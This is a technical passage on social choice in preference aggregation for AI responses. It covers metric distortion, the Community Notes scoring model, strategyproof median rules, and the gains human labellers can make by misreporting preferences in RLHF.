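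Named axes would still have advantages over a learned rotation. People can understand and argue about a question of formality, a developer can make someone responsible for the answer, and the axis keeps its meaning after the next training run. But whoever chooses the axes has considerable power over the result, as the example shows. Chen and colleagues criticise methods in which the designer picks a few axes, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, because people's preferences are more complex than that. A sensible compromise might be to name the axes only for decisions that a published policy has to explain, and to use one of the rotation-proof rules elsewhere.

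### When the mean maximises total reward

PAL's reward is minus the squared distance, so the mean appears to maximise users' total reward. This is true only if a unit of squared distance matters equally to everyone. Suppose user $i$'s satisfaction is $-s_i\lVert y-a_i\rVert^2$, where $s_i$ measures how much distance matters to that user. The total is then greatest at

$$\frac{\sum_i s_i\,a_i}{\sum_i s_i}$$

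If distance matters three times as much to A as to B and C, the best response moves from (1.33, 1) to (2.4, 0.6).

Rankings contain no information about $s_i$, since multiplying all of one user's rewards by a positive number leaves the ranking unchanged. Noisy choices contain a little, because a larger $s_i$ makes a user's choices more consistent, but so can careful reading. Chen and colleagues allow the function that turns reward differences into probabilities to vary between users, and then we can't use the comparisons to tell the two explanations apart.

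*Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) assumes that all users' rewards are on a common scale. In its model, a user's reward is the inner product of a response with the user's own vector, and every user's vector has length one. The average vector then determines which response has the highest total reward. A developer can estimate this average from one comparison per person in a large sample, provided the comparisons can test differences in any direction. To avoid very unequal outcomes, the developer also needs to know how widely people's rewards vary around the average. This requires at least two comparisons from each person, which can reveal the entire distribution.

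Other ways of combining rewards have the same weakness. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) estimates a reward model for each person and merges the rewards using a family of rules that satisfy six axioms. But the merged reward means little if the individual rewards are on different scales.

The mean needs less justification when the response is for a single new user. PAL suggests starting such a user at the average of the known users. If the new user comes from the same population, the mean minimises the expected squared distance from their ideal point, while the geometric median minimises the expected distance. PAL takes the average before applying the learned map, so with a nonlinear map the starting point isn't exactly the mean in the preference space. A poor starting point also does limited harm because the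 user's own comparisons soon replace it, whereas a response that everyone has to share doesn't improve in this way.

### How much can rankings alone lose?

A developer may trust a model's predicted rankings but not its distances. Metric distortion measures how much worse a response chosen from the rankings alone can be than the best one. It is the worst-case ratio of the chosen response's average distance from the users to the lowest average distance of any response, over all arrangements of users and responses that fit the rankings. It assumes only that the distances obey the triangle inequality, whereas the distortion in the previous section used satisfaction levels between 0 and 1.

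Suppose half the users prefer response $y$, half prefer $z$, and a rule picks $y$. The rankings fit an arrangement in which $z$'s supporters are exactly at $z$, two units from $y$, and $y$'s supporters are halfway between the two. The average distance is then 1.5 for $y$ and 0.5 for $z$, a ratio of 3. If the rule picks $z$ instead, the mirror-image arrangement gives the same ratio, so no rule that picks without randomness can guarantee a ratio below 3. Tossing a coin gives an average distance of 1 and a ratio of 2.

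The users' average distance to a Condorcet winner $w$ is at most three times the lowest average distance to any response. Let $z$ be the response with the lowest average distance, and let $\delta$ be the distance between $w$ and $z$. At least half the users prefer $w$ to $z$, and each of them is at least $\delta/2$ from $z$, so the average distance to $z$ is at least $\delta/4$. The remaining users, at most half, are each at most $\delta$ further from $w$ than from $z$, so the average distance to $w$ is at most $\delta/2$ more than the average distance to $z$. Since $\delta/2$ is at most twice the average distance to $z$, the average distance to $w$ is at most three times the average distance to $z$.

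If a response keeps only a share $q$ of the users against its strongest rival, the same argument gives a limit of $2/q-1$. The mean of a log-concave population keeps at least 36.8% of the users, so its limit is about 4.4.

Even without a Condorcet winner, some response always achieves a distortion of 3. *Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion* (Cai, Frank and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple rule, Plurality Veto, that finds one. Each response starts with one point for every user who likes it best. Users then take turns removing a point from the response they like least among those that still have points, and the last response left wins. If three responses form a symmetric cycle, they all start with the same score, and the order of the turns decides the winner.

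Randomised rules took longer to improve. Charikar and co-authors (2023) found the first randomised rule with a limit below 3, at 2.753, in *Breaking the Metric Voting Distortion Barrier*. Cai and colleagues have now reached 2.1248, very close to the proven minimum of 2.11264. Their rule extends the game behind maximal lotteries. In a simpler version, one player draws two responses from a distribution, the other player picks one, and a random user chooses a favourite among the three. The first player's equilibrium distribution is the lottery, and the developer draws one response from it.

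What the developer has asked users also matters, as *Improved Metric Distortion Bounds for Deterministic Weighted-Tournament Voting Rules* (2026) and Cai and colleagues report:

| Rule and information | Worst-case ratio |
|---|---|
| Condorcet winner, if there is one | 3 |
| Best rule without randomness, full rankings | 3 |
| Best lottery, full rankings | between 2.1126 and 2.1248 |
| Best lottery, each response's share of first choices in every group of three | 2.33 |
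| Best lottery, percentages for each pair | 3 |
| Best lottery, only the winner of each pair | 4 |

With ordinary pairwise data, a lottery's worst case is no better than that of the best fixed choice based on full rankings. Asking users to pick the best of three responses would allow a real improvement.

A developer might want a lottery that is easier to explain. *Beating Metric Distortion 3 by Randomizing over Two Candidates* (Seddighin and Seddighin, 2026) proves that a lottery over two responses is enough to get below 3, though the improvement it guarantees in general is minuscule. If half the users share a favourite, choosing it two-thirds of the time and a suitable second response otherwise lowers the limit to 2.33. No two-response lottery could guarantee a lower limit than 2.33 in general.

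These ratios hold however badly a model has estimated the distances, as long as the rankings are right. A developer with reliable distances can instead calculate which draft has the lowest average distance and choose it. The guarantees apply only to plain distance. With squared distance, moving $z$'s supporters slightly beyond $z$ in the first example raises the ratio to about 5.8.

### Community Notes

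One spatial rule already operates on a large scale. On X, contributors to Community Notes write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other contributors rate how helpful the notes are. The system then has to decide which notes to show to everybody. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*, a 2026 study, reproduces the core formula, which predicts rater $u$'s rating of note $n$ as

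$$\hat r_{un}=\mu+i_u+i_n+f_u f_n$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average tendency, $i_u$ is the rater's leniency, and $f_u$ and $f_n$ are the positions of the rater and the note on one learned viewpoint axis. $i_n$ is the support for the note that viewpoint and leniency don't explain. X shows a note if $i_n$ is above a threshold. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* fits the model with a penalty on the intercepts five times as heavy as the one on the positions, so viewpoint accounts for as much of the support as it can.

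The formula is closely related to the ideal-point reward, which in one dimension also splits into a term for the user, a term for the response ($-y^2$) and a product of their positions. If raters judged notes only by distance, $i_n$ would be highest for the note nearest to zero on the viewpoint axis. Because the model fits $i_n$ freely, a note can also score high because it is better written or better sourced.

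The rule can go against a large majority. Suppose 90% of raters are at viewpoint 1 and 10% are at −1, and they rate two notes. Everyone in the larger camp and nobody in the smaller one finds the first note helpful, while 70% of each camp find the second helpful. Overall, 90% of raters support the first note and 70% support the second. But at viewpoint zero, halfway between the camps, the predicted support is 50% for the first note and 70% for the second, so the second scores higher.

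This depends on where zero is. The model fits the same ratings equally well with zero at the average rater's viewpoint, where the first note's predicted support is 90%. The ratings can't fix the position of zero, just as they can't fix the rotation of a learned space, so it depends on the penalties used in fitting. The penalty on note intercepts favours the point halfway between the camps, where one-sided notes from either camp need no intercept. The penalty on raters' positions pulls zero towards the average rater. The penalty settings therefore help to determine how much protection a minority gets.

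The axis seems to measure real political disagreement. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2026), in *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, compared 1.9 million notes and 135 million ratings with ideological data from 13 countries and found that the algorithm captures the main polarising dimension. Their title indicates that they think the rule leaves too much polarising content without a note. In October 2026, eNCA's *X Community Notes 'failed' to flag US election falsehoods, study says* reported that the system had failed to flag the vast majority of false claims about the US midterm elections. The selection rule may not be the only cause, since a post also needs someone to write a note and enough people to rate it. But a threshold lets the system select nothing, which a developer who has to set a default can't do.

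X announced a pilot of a new scoring method for Community Notes in November 2025, according to a public comment to the Oversight Board (2025). Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, object that the model gives every rater equal influence over a note's estimated quality once it has accounted for ideology. Meta's *Community Notes* page, updated in September 2026, describes a similar feature on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. AI systems now write some of the notes on X, and a tracker run by Indicator put their share of the notes rated helpful at about 23% on a seven-day average. Community Notes is therefore already choosing among AI-written responses for people who disagree.

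## Can users gain by misreporting their preferences?

If a developer picks the median ideal point on a line, no user can gain by misreporting. In several dimensions, taking the median on each axis separately keeps this property for users who judge by distance. Users can sometimes gain by misreporting under the mean, the geometric median and most ways of training a reward model.

A rule is *strategyproof* if no user can get a response they like better by reporting false preferences, whatever the other users report. Allan Gibbard (1973) and Mark Satterthwaite (1975) independently proved that very few rules are strategyproof.

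**Theorem (Gibbard–Satterthwaite).** Suppose users may rank the responses in any order, and a deterministic rule picks one response from their rankings. If at least three responses can win and the rule is strategyproof, then it is a dictatorship, meaning one fixed user always gets their favourite among the responses that can win.

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies only when at least three responses can win and users may rank them in any order. It therefore does not cover a majority vote between two responses, or choosing the median on a line when preferences are single-peaked, since single-peaked preferences exclude some rankings.

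Users can also gain by misreporting under the Borda score, which standard reward-model training follows. In the earlier example, 55% of users were at 0 and 45% at 2.6, and the response at 1 ranked above the one at 0. If more than 35% of all users, all of them at 0, falsely claim to prefer the response at 5 to the one at 1, the response at 0 ranks first. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) credits Siththaranjan and co-authors with showing that Borda aggregation gives annotators an incentive to misreport, and concludes that annotators become strategic once they understand the rule.

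### The median and the mean on a line

The five users want answers of 50, 100, 200, 400 and 900 words. If the developer uses the average, 330, the user who wants 400 words can report 750 and get exactly 400. The others can exaggerate too. If reports may range from 0 to 5,000, the user who wants 900 can report 4,500 while everyone else reports 0, which makes the average 900. No user could then do better by changing only their own report. If the developer instead uses the median, truthful reports give 200 words, and no user can get a length they prefer by lying.

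**Theorem.** If the number of users is odd and their preferences are single-peaked, a rule that picks the median reported ideal point is strategyproof.

*Proof.* Fix the other users' reports, and let $m$ be the median when a given user is honest. If the user's ideal point is at $m$, they already have their favourite. If it is to the left of $m$, any other report at $m$ or to its left leaves the median where it is. A report to the right of $m$ either leaves it there or moves it further right, away from the user's favourite. The same argument works on the other side. ∎

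Groups can't gain either. The median moves to the right of $m$ only if at least one user with an ideal point at $m$ or to its left reports a point to the right of $m$, and that user ends up worse off.

Users can still gain by misreporting if the developer asks the wrong question, though. In the earlier example with drafts of 120 and 250 words, the user who wants 200 words prefers the shorter draft. If the developer asks for ideal lengths and picks the draft nearest the median, that user gets the 250-word draft by reporting 200, but the 120-word draft by reporting 100. The developer can remove this incentive to misreport by asking users for their favourite draft and taking the median of those.

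### Moulin's fixed votes

In 1980, the economist Hervé Moulin described every strategyproof rule on a line that treats users alike and uses only their reported ideal points. Such a rule takes the median of the $n$ reports and $n+1$ fixed votes. The developer sets the fixed votes in advance and may place them infinitely far to either side. If the rule must also never pick a response when every user would prefer another, $n-1$ fixed votes are enough.

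With five users, there are four fixed votes. Placing two at each end gives the ordinary median, while placing all four at 0 gives the shortest length that anyone reports. Placing two at 300 words and one at each end makes 300 a default that changes only if at least four of the five users want to move it in the same direction. Only three of the five users above want less than 300, so it stays. A developer can therefore require a supermajority when the options lie on a line without giving anyone a reason to lie.

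### One median per axis

Under a strategyproof rule, each user in effect gets their favourite response from a menu that depends only on the other users' reports. This idea comes from Barberà and Peleg. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) applies it to AI models.

Under the coordinate-wise median, each user's menu is a box with sides parallel to the axes. The three users are at A = (4, 0), B = (0, 3) and C = (0, 0), with detail on the first axis and formality on the second. Given A's and B's reports, C can choose any level of detail from 0 to 4 and any formality from 0 to 3, so C gets (0, 0). User A can choose only the formality, because B and C both report zero detail. A user who judges by distance wants the point of the box nearest their ideal point, and the coordinate-wise median selects that point if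 they report truthfully.

For an odd number of users in a plane, taking the median on each of two perpendicular axes is essentially the only strategyproof rule. Goel and Hann-Caruthers (2020), in *Optimality of the coordinate-wise median mechanism for strategyproof facility location*, collect the relevant theorems, which assume that users judge by distance and that the rule treats them alike. Kim and Roush proved that every continuous strategyproof rule of this kind takes the median of the users' positions and $n+1$ fixed points on each axis. Peters and co-authors proved that if the rule must also never pick a response when another is better for someone and worse for nobody, it must use the users' positions alone.

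Border and Jordan (1983) showed that taking the median on each axis remains strategyproof even if some users care more about detail and others more about formality, as long as each user's dissatisfaction is a sum of separate terms for the axes. If preferences may also include interactions between axes, however small, the only strategyproof rules that respect unanimity are dictatorships. Zhou later extended this impossibility to any convex feasible set in which the possible outcomes span at least two dimensions.

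The three users show what goes wrong. Suppose A thinks extra formality partly makes up for missing detail, so that A's dissatisfaction is

$$(y_1-4)^2+y_2^2+(y_1-4)\,y_2$$

Honest reports give (0, 0), where A's dissatisfaction is 16. If A reports (4, 2) instead, the result is (0, 2) and A's dissatisfaction falls to 12. PAL assumes that everyone measures distance the same way, so the users it fits would never gain by misreporting like this, but real users might.

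The developer also has to fix the axes before seeing the reports, because otherwise a user can gain by misreporting to change them. With honest reports, the earlier convention of pointing the first axis along the widest disagreement selects (0.99, 1.73), which is 2 units from C. If C reports (−2, −0.75), the axes turn back to detail and formality, and the medians select (0, 0), which is C's true ideal point.

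Groups can gain by misreporting even when the axes are fixed. Users A and B both prefer (1.44, 1.92) to (0, 0), and the rule selects (1.44, 1.92) if they both report it. Any majority can do the same with any point it prefers to the rule's result, because a point that more than half the users report is the median on every axis. The coordinate-wise median therefore resists misreporting by groups only when no majority prefers another point to its result.

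### The loss from using medians

In the plane, the coordinate-wise median never produces a total distance more than about 41% above the minimum. For an odd number of users $n$, Goel and Hann-Caruthers prove that the worst-case ratio is

$$\sqrt2\,\frac{\sqrt{n^2+1}}{n+1}$$

which is 1.118 for three users and approaches $\sqrt2$ as the population grows. They also prove that no other strategyproof rule that treats users alike and avoids randomness has a lower worst case. With three users, the worst arrangement is (2, 0), (−2, 0) and (0, 1). The coordinate-wise median is (0, 0), with a total distance of 5, while (0, 1) has a total of 4.47.

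In $d$ dimensions the ratio is at most $\sqrt d$, because the coordinate-wise median minimises total Manhattan distance, which is between one and $\sqrt d$ times the ordinary distance. This guarantee is weak in a learned space, since in 50 dimensions it allows a total distance about seven times the minimum.

### How much can a user gain from the geometric median?

The geometric median minimises the total distance to users' points but isn't strategyproof. El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2021), in *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median*, measure the incentive to lie as a ratio. A rule is $\alpha$-strategyproof if a user who reports honestly is never more than $1+\alpha$ times as far from the result as they would be if they told their best lie.

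Their simplest example has three users, one of them extremely far to the right. As an earlier section explained, three equal pulls cancel only when they are 120° apart. The distant user's pull always points right, so the result must lie on a line through the second user's ideal point. If the third user reports honestly, the result is the point where this line makes a 60° angle with the direction to the third user's ideal point. By lying, the third user can move the result to the point on the line nearest their ideal. The honest result is $2/\sqrt3$, or about 1.15, times as far from their ideal as that nearest point. The gain is often much smaller. With users A, B and C, C's best lie brings the geometric median only 0.4% closer to C's ideal point.

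El-Mhamdi and colleagues prove that no value of $\alpha$ covers every population. For a large population with a smooth distribution in at least five dimensions, they find a limit that depends on its shape. Let $H$ be the matrix of second derivatives of the average distance to users, measured at the geometric median. With high probability, $\alpha$ is then at most about

$$\max_{\lVert u\rVert=1}\frac{\lVert Hu\rVert}{u^\top Hu}-1$$

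If the population is equally spread in every direction, the limit is zero. Otherwise, it lies between $\frac{1+\Lambda}{2\sqrt\Lambda}-1$ and $\Lambda-1$, where $\Lambda$ is the ratio of the largest eigenvalue of $H$ to the smallest. For $\Lambda=4$, the limit is between 25% and 300%.

The geometric median moves further when pulled along the axis on which users differ most than when pulled equally hard across it. Users can exploit this by reporting points closer to that axis. El-Mhamdi and colleagues warn that such reports make the population look more polarised, which strengthens the incentive to lie again. The developer could shrink the polarised dimensions before calculating the median, but how to find the right scaling is an open problem.

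These ratios can make the problem look worse than it is, because a large ratio requires an ideal point already very close to the result. In the earlier single cloud of a million users with a standard deviation of 3, one user can shift the geometric median by only about 0.000005 units. Groups have more influence. El-Mhamdi and colleagues simulated 5,000 people who shared an ideal point and lied together, alongside 500,000 other voters. The group's proportional gain grew as the population became more elongated.

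### Strategic answers in reward learning

Users of a reward model answer comparisons instead of reporting their ideal points, and an algorithm estimates what they want from their answers. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) study $k$ labellers who each answer $n$ fixed comparisons. Each labeller's reward is a weighted sum of a response's $d$ features. Labellers care about the final policy the developer trains, and they can answer as if they had different weights.

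They show that two existing methods for diverse preferences are open to manipulation. One of these, Pessimistic Social Welfare, estimates each person's reward and chooses the policy with the highest average, after allowing for uncertainty. Suppose labeller 1 has weights (1, 0), labeller 2 has weights (0, 1), and the two available responses have these features:

| Response | Features | Reward for labeller 1 | Reward for labeller 2 |
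|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | (1/2, 1/2) | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| $b$ | (3/4, 0) | 3/4 | 0 |

With honest answers, $a$ has the higher total and wins. If labeller 1 answers as if their weights were (1, −1), the estimated total falls to 1/2 for $a$ and stays at 3/4 for $b$, so $b$ wins. Labeller 1 gains 1/4 and labeller 2 loses 1/2. The other method, MaxMin-RLHF, maximises the reward of the worst-off person, and a similar example shows that a labeller can gain by misreporting there too.

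In an extreme example, a single liar destroys almost all of the achievable reward. The liar claims to care intensely about a feature that matters to nobody, and the method lets one person's weights count as much as everyone else's combined. Limiting the size of each person's weights relative to the others' would prevent this particular attack.

Complete strategyproofness can also greatly reduce the average reward. Kleine Buening and colleagues use the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, and Gibbard's later version for rules that use chance, to prove that with $k$ labellers, any strategyproof method achieves at most $1/k$ of the best possible average reward in the worst case. Suppose each labeller has a different favourite worth 1 to them, they all share a second choice worth almost 1, and every other response is worth almost nothing to them. If one labeller dictates the choice, their favourite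 gives a total reward of about 1, while the shared second choice would give almost $k$.

### The Pessimistic Median of MLEs

Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid this limit by adding an assumption and accepting approximate strategyproofness. Their algorithm is called the Pessimistic Median of MLEs, after the maximum likelihood estimates it starts from. It has five steps:

1. For each labeller, find the weights that make their answers most likely.
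2. Draw a confidence region around each estimate. It is smaller when the labeller has answered more comparisons.
3. Take one set of weights from each region and find the median on each feature. Repeat this for every possible combination to get a set of plausible medians.
4. Score each policy by its average reward under the least favourable of those medians.
5. Choose the policy with the highest score.

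The extra assumption is that a policy can set the average level of each feature independently, so the achievable combinations form a box. Responses $a$ and $b$ above don't form one, because labeller 1 can get more of the first feature only by giving up the second. In a box, the best policy sets each feature to its maximum if the median weight on that feature is positive and to its minimum if the median weight is negative. A separate majority vote between more and less therefore decides each feature, and nobody could gain by lying if the algorithm knew everyone's reported weights exactly.

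In practice it has to estimate the weights, and the errors leave some room for manipulation. With probability at least $1-\delta$, labeller $i$ can gain at most a constant times

$$\kappa_i\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(k/\delta)}{n}}$$

where $\kappa_i$ is larger when the labeller's comparisons contain little information about some possible policies. If everyone is honest, the loss in average reward is at most a constant times

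$$\sqrt{\frac{d\log(k/\delta)}{k}}+k\,\kappa^*\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(k/\delta)}{n}}$$

where $\kappa^*$ measures how poorly the comparisons cover the best policy.

Because of the factor of $k$, bringing the second term down to 0.1 with 100 labellers and ten features would take about ten million comparisons from each labeller, ignoring constants, logarithms and coverage. The median PRISM user in the benchmark described earlier supplied 22. The bound may be far from tight, but it guarantees nothing useful at realistic sample sizes.

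The first term has a more basic problem, because the proof relies on the median weight approaching the mean as the number of labellers grows. This is true of symmetric populations but not in general. If 60% of labellers give a feature a weight of 1 and 40% give it −2, the median is 1 and the mean is −0.2, however many labellers there are. The algorithm would then maximise a feature that lowers the average reward.

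### When honesty is the best answer

Wojtowicz and colleagues consider a model that repeatedly chooses between two responses, again with linear rewards. Let $\alpha_z$ be the difference in features between the two responses to query $z$, and let $q_z$ be the model's probability of choosing the first. They summarise the model's effect on everyone by one vector, its *impact*:

$$\psi=\mathbb{E}_z\big[(q_z-\tfrac12)\,\alpha_z\big]$$

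A user with weights $\theta_i$ gains $\theta_i\cdot\psi$ compared with tossing a coin for each query. If users vote on each query separately, and an extra vote for a response never makes that response less likely to be chosen, each user does best by voting honestly on every query.

If training and deployment use the same mix of queries, ordinary RLHF on pooled labels has the same effect as asking a random labeller to decide each query. This makes RLHF strategyproof when labellers answer without error. If their answers are noisy, a labeller can gain by answering more consistently than they would if they were honest.

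This is consistent with the Borda example, where users gain by lying because the developer then trains the model to write only the top-ranked response. Suppose the model instead drew two of its three responses at random and chose between them with the fitted probabilities. Users at 0 who falsely ranked the response at 5 above the one at 1 would see the response at 5 more often. Whether users gain by lying therefore depends on what the developer does with the reward model after fitting it. Kleine Buening and colleagues' labellers also face a developer who looks for the single best policy.

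If the same labellers judge every query, the result is a random dictatorship, in which each person decides a fixed share of queries. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that one set of model weights can reproduce its average effect on every user, exactly or as closely as the developer likes. The worst-case welfare loss under a random dictatorship has no limit, because a large group with a weak preference can outweigh a few people who care intensely. This pattern didn't arise in their four datasets, and the losses there were limited. One dataset covered 2,387 people judging language-model responses, and some of them were still worse off than if the model had chosen at random.

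### Do people actually misreport?

The case that strategic annotators already distort language models is still mostly theoretical. In the first version of their paper, Wojtowicz and colleagues wrote that misreporting isn't a major issue for present chatbots, though they expect it to matter more as AI systems make more consequential decisions. A hired annotator usually has little stake in the final model and doesn't know how others have answered. Testing can't easily settle the matter because, as El-Mhamdi and colleagues point out, researchers who fail to find a successful manipulation may just not have searched well enough.

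There is better evidence that annotators answer unreliably than that they misreport deliberately. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports experiments on two datasets in which annotators' inconsistencies leaned systematically in a particular direction. Removing the least consistent annotators reversed the majority's judgement of harm for 18.6% of prompts. A developer who sees skewed labels therefore can't assume that anyone is lying. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists inattention, strategy, ideology and the way platforms select labellers as possible causes.

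The survey also describes payment schemes that reward truthful answers even when there is no correct answer. Kleine Buening and colleagues consider payments often impractical. Payments are especially hard to apply to ordinary users, who are unvetted and may care about the result. *Users as Annotators* (2025) notes that most earlier work on incentives assumes annotators are contracted professionals, and proposes filtering and weighting users' labels by estimated quality. This could remove careless answers, but a determined liar could still pass the filter by answering carefully and consistently.

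Personalisation may discourage some misreporting. If the same comparisons determine both a user's own responses and a shared default, exaggerating to move the default makes the user's own responses worse. But with PAL, everyone's comparisons also shape the learned map and the prototypes. The theorems about medians assume a fixed space, so they don't cover a user who tries to change the space.

They also don't cover someone who votes more than once. In the single cloud, fake accounts equal in number to 1% of the real users could move the median along any chosen axis by about 0.04 units, thousands of times further than one honest account could.
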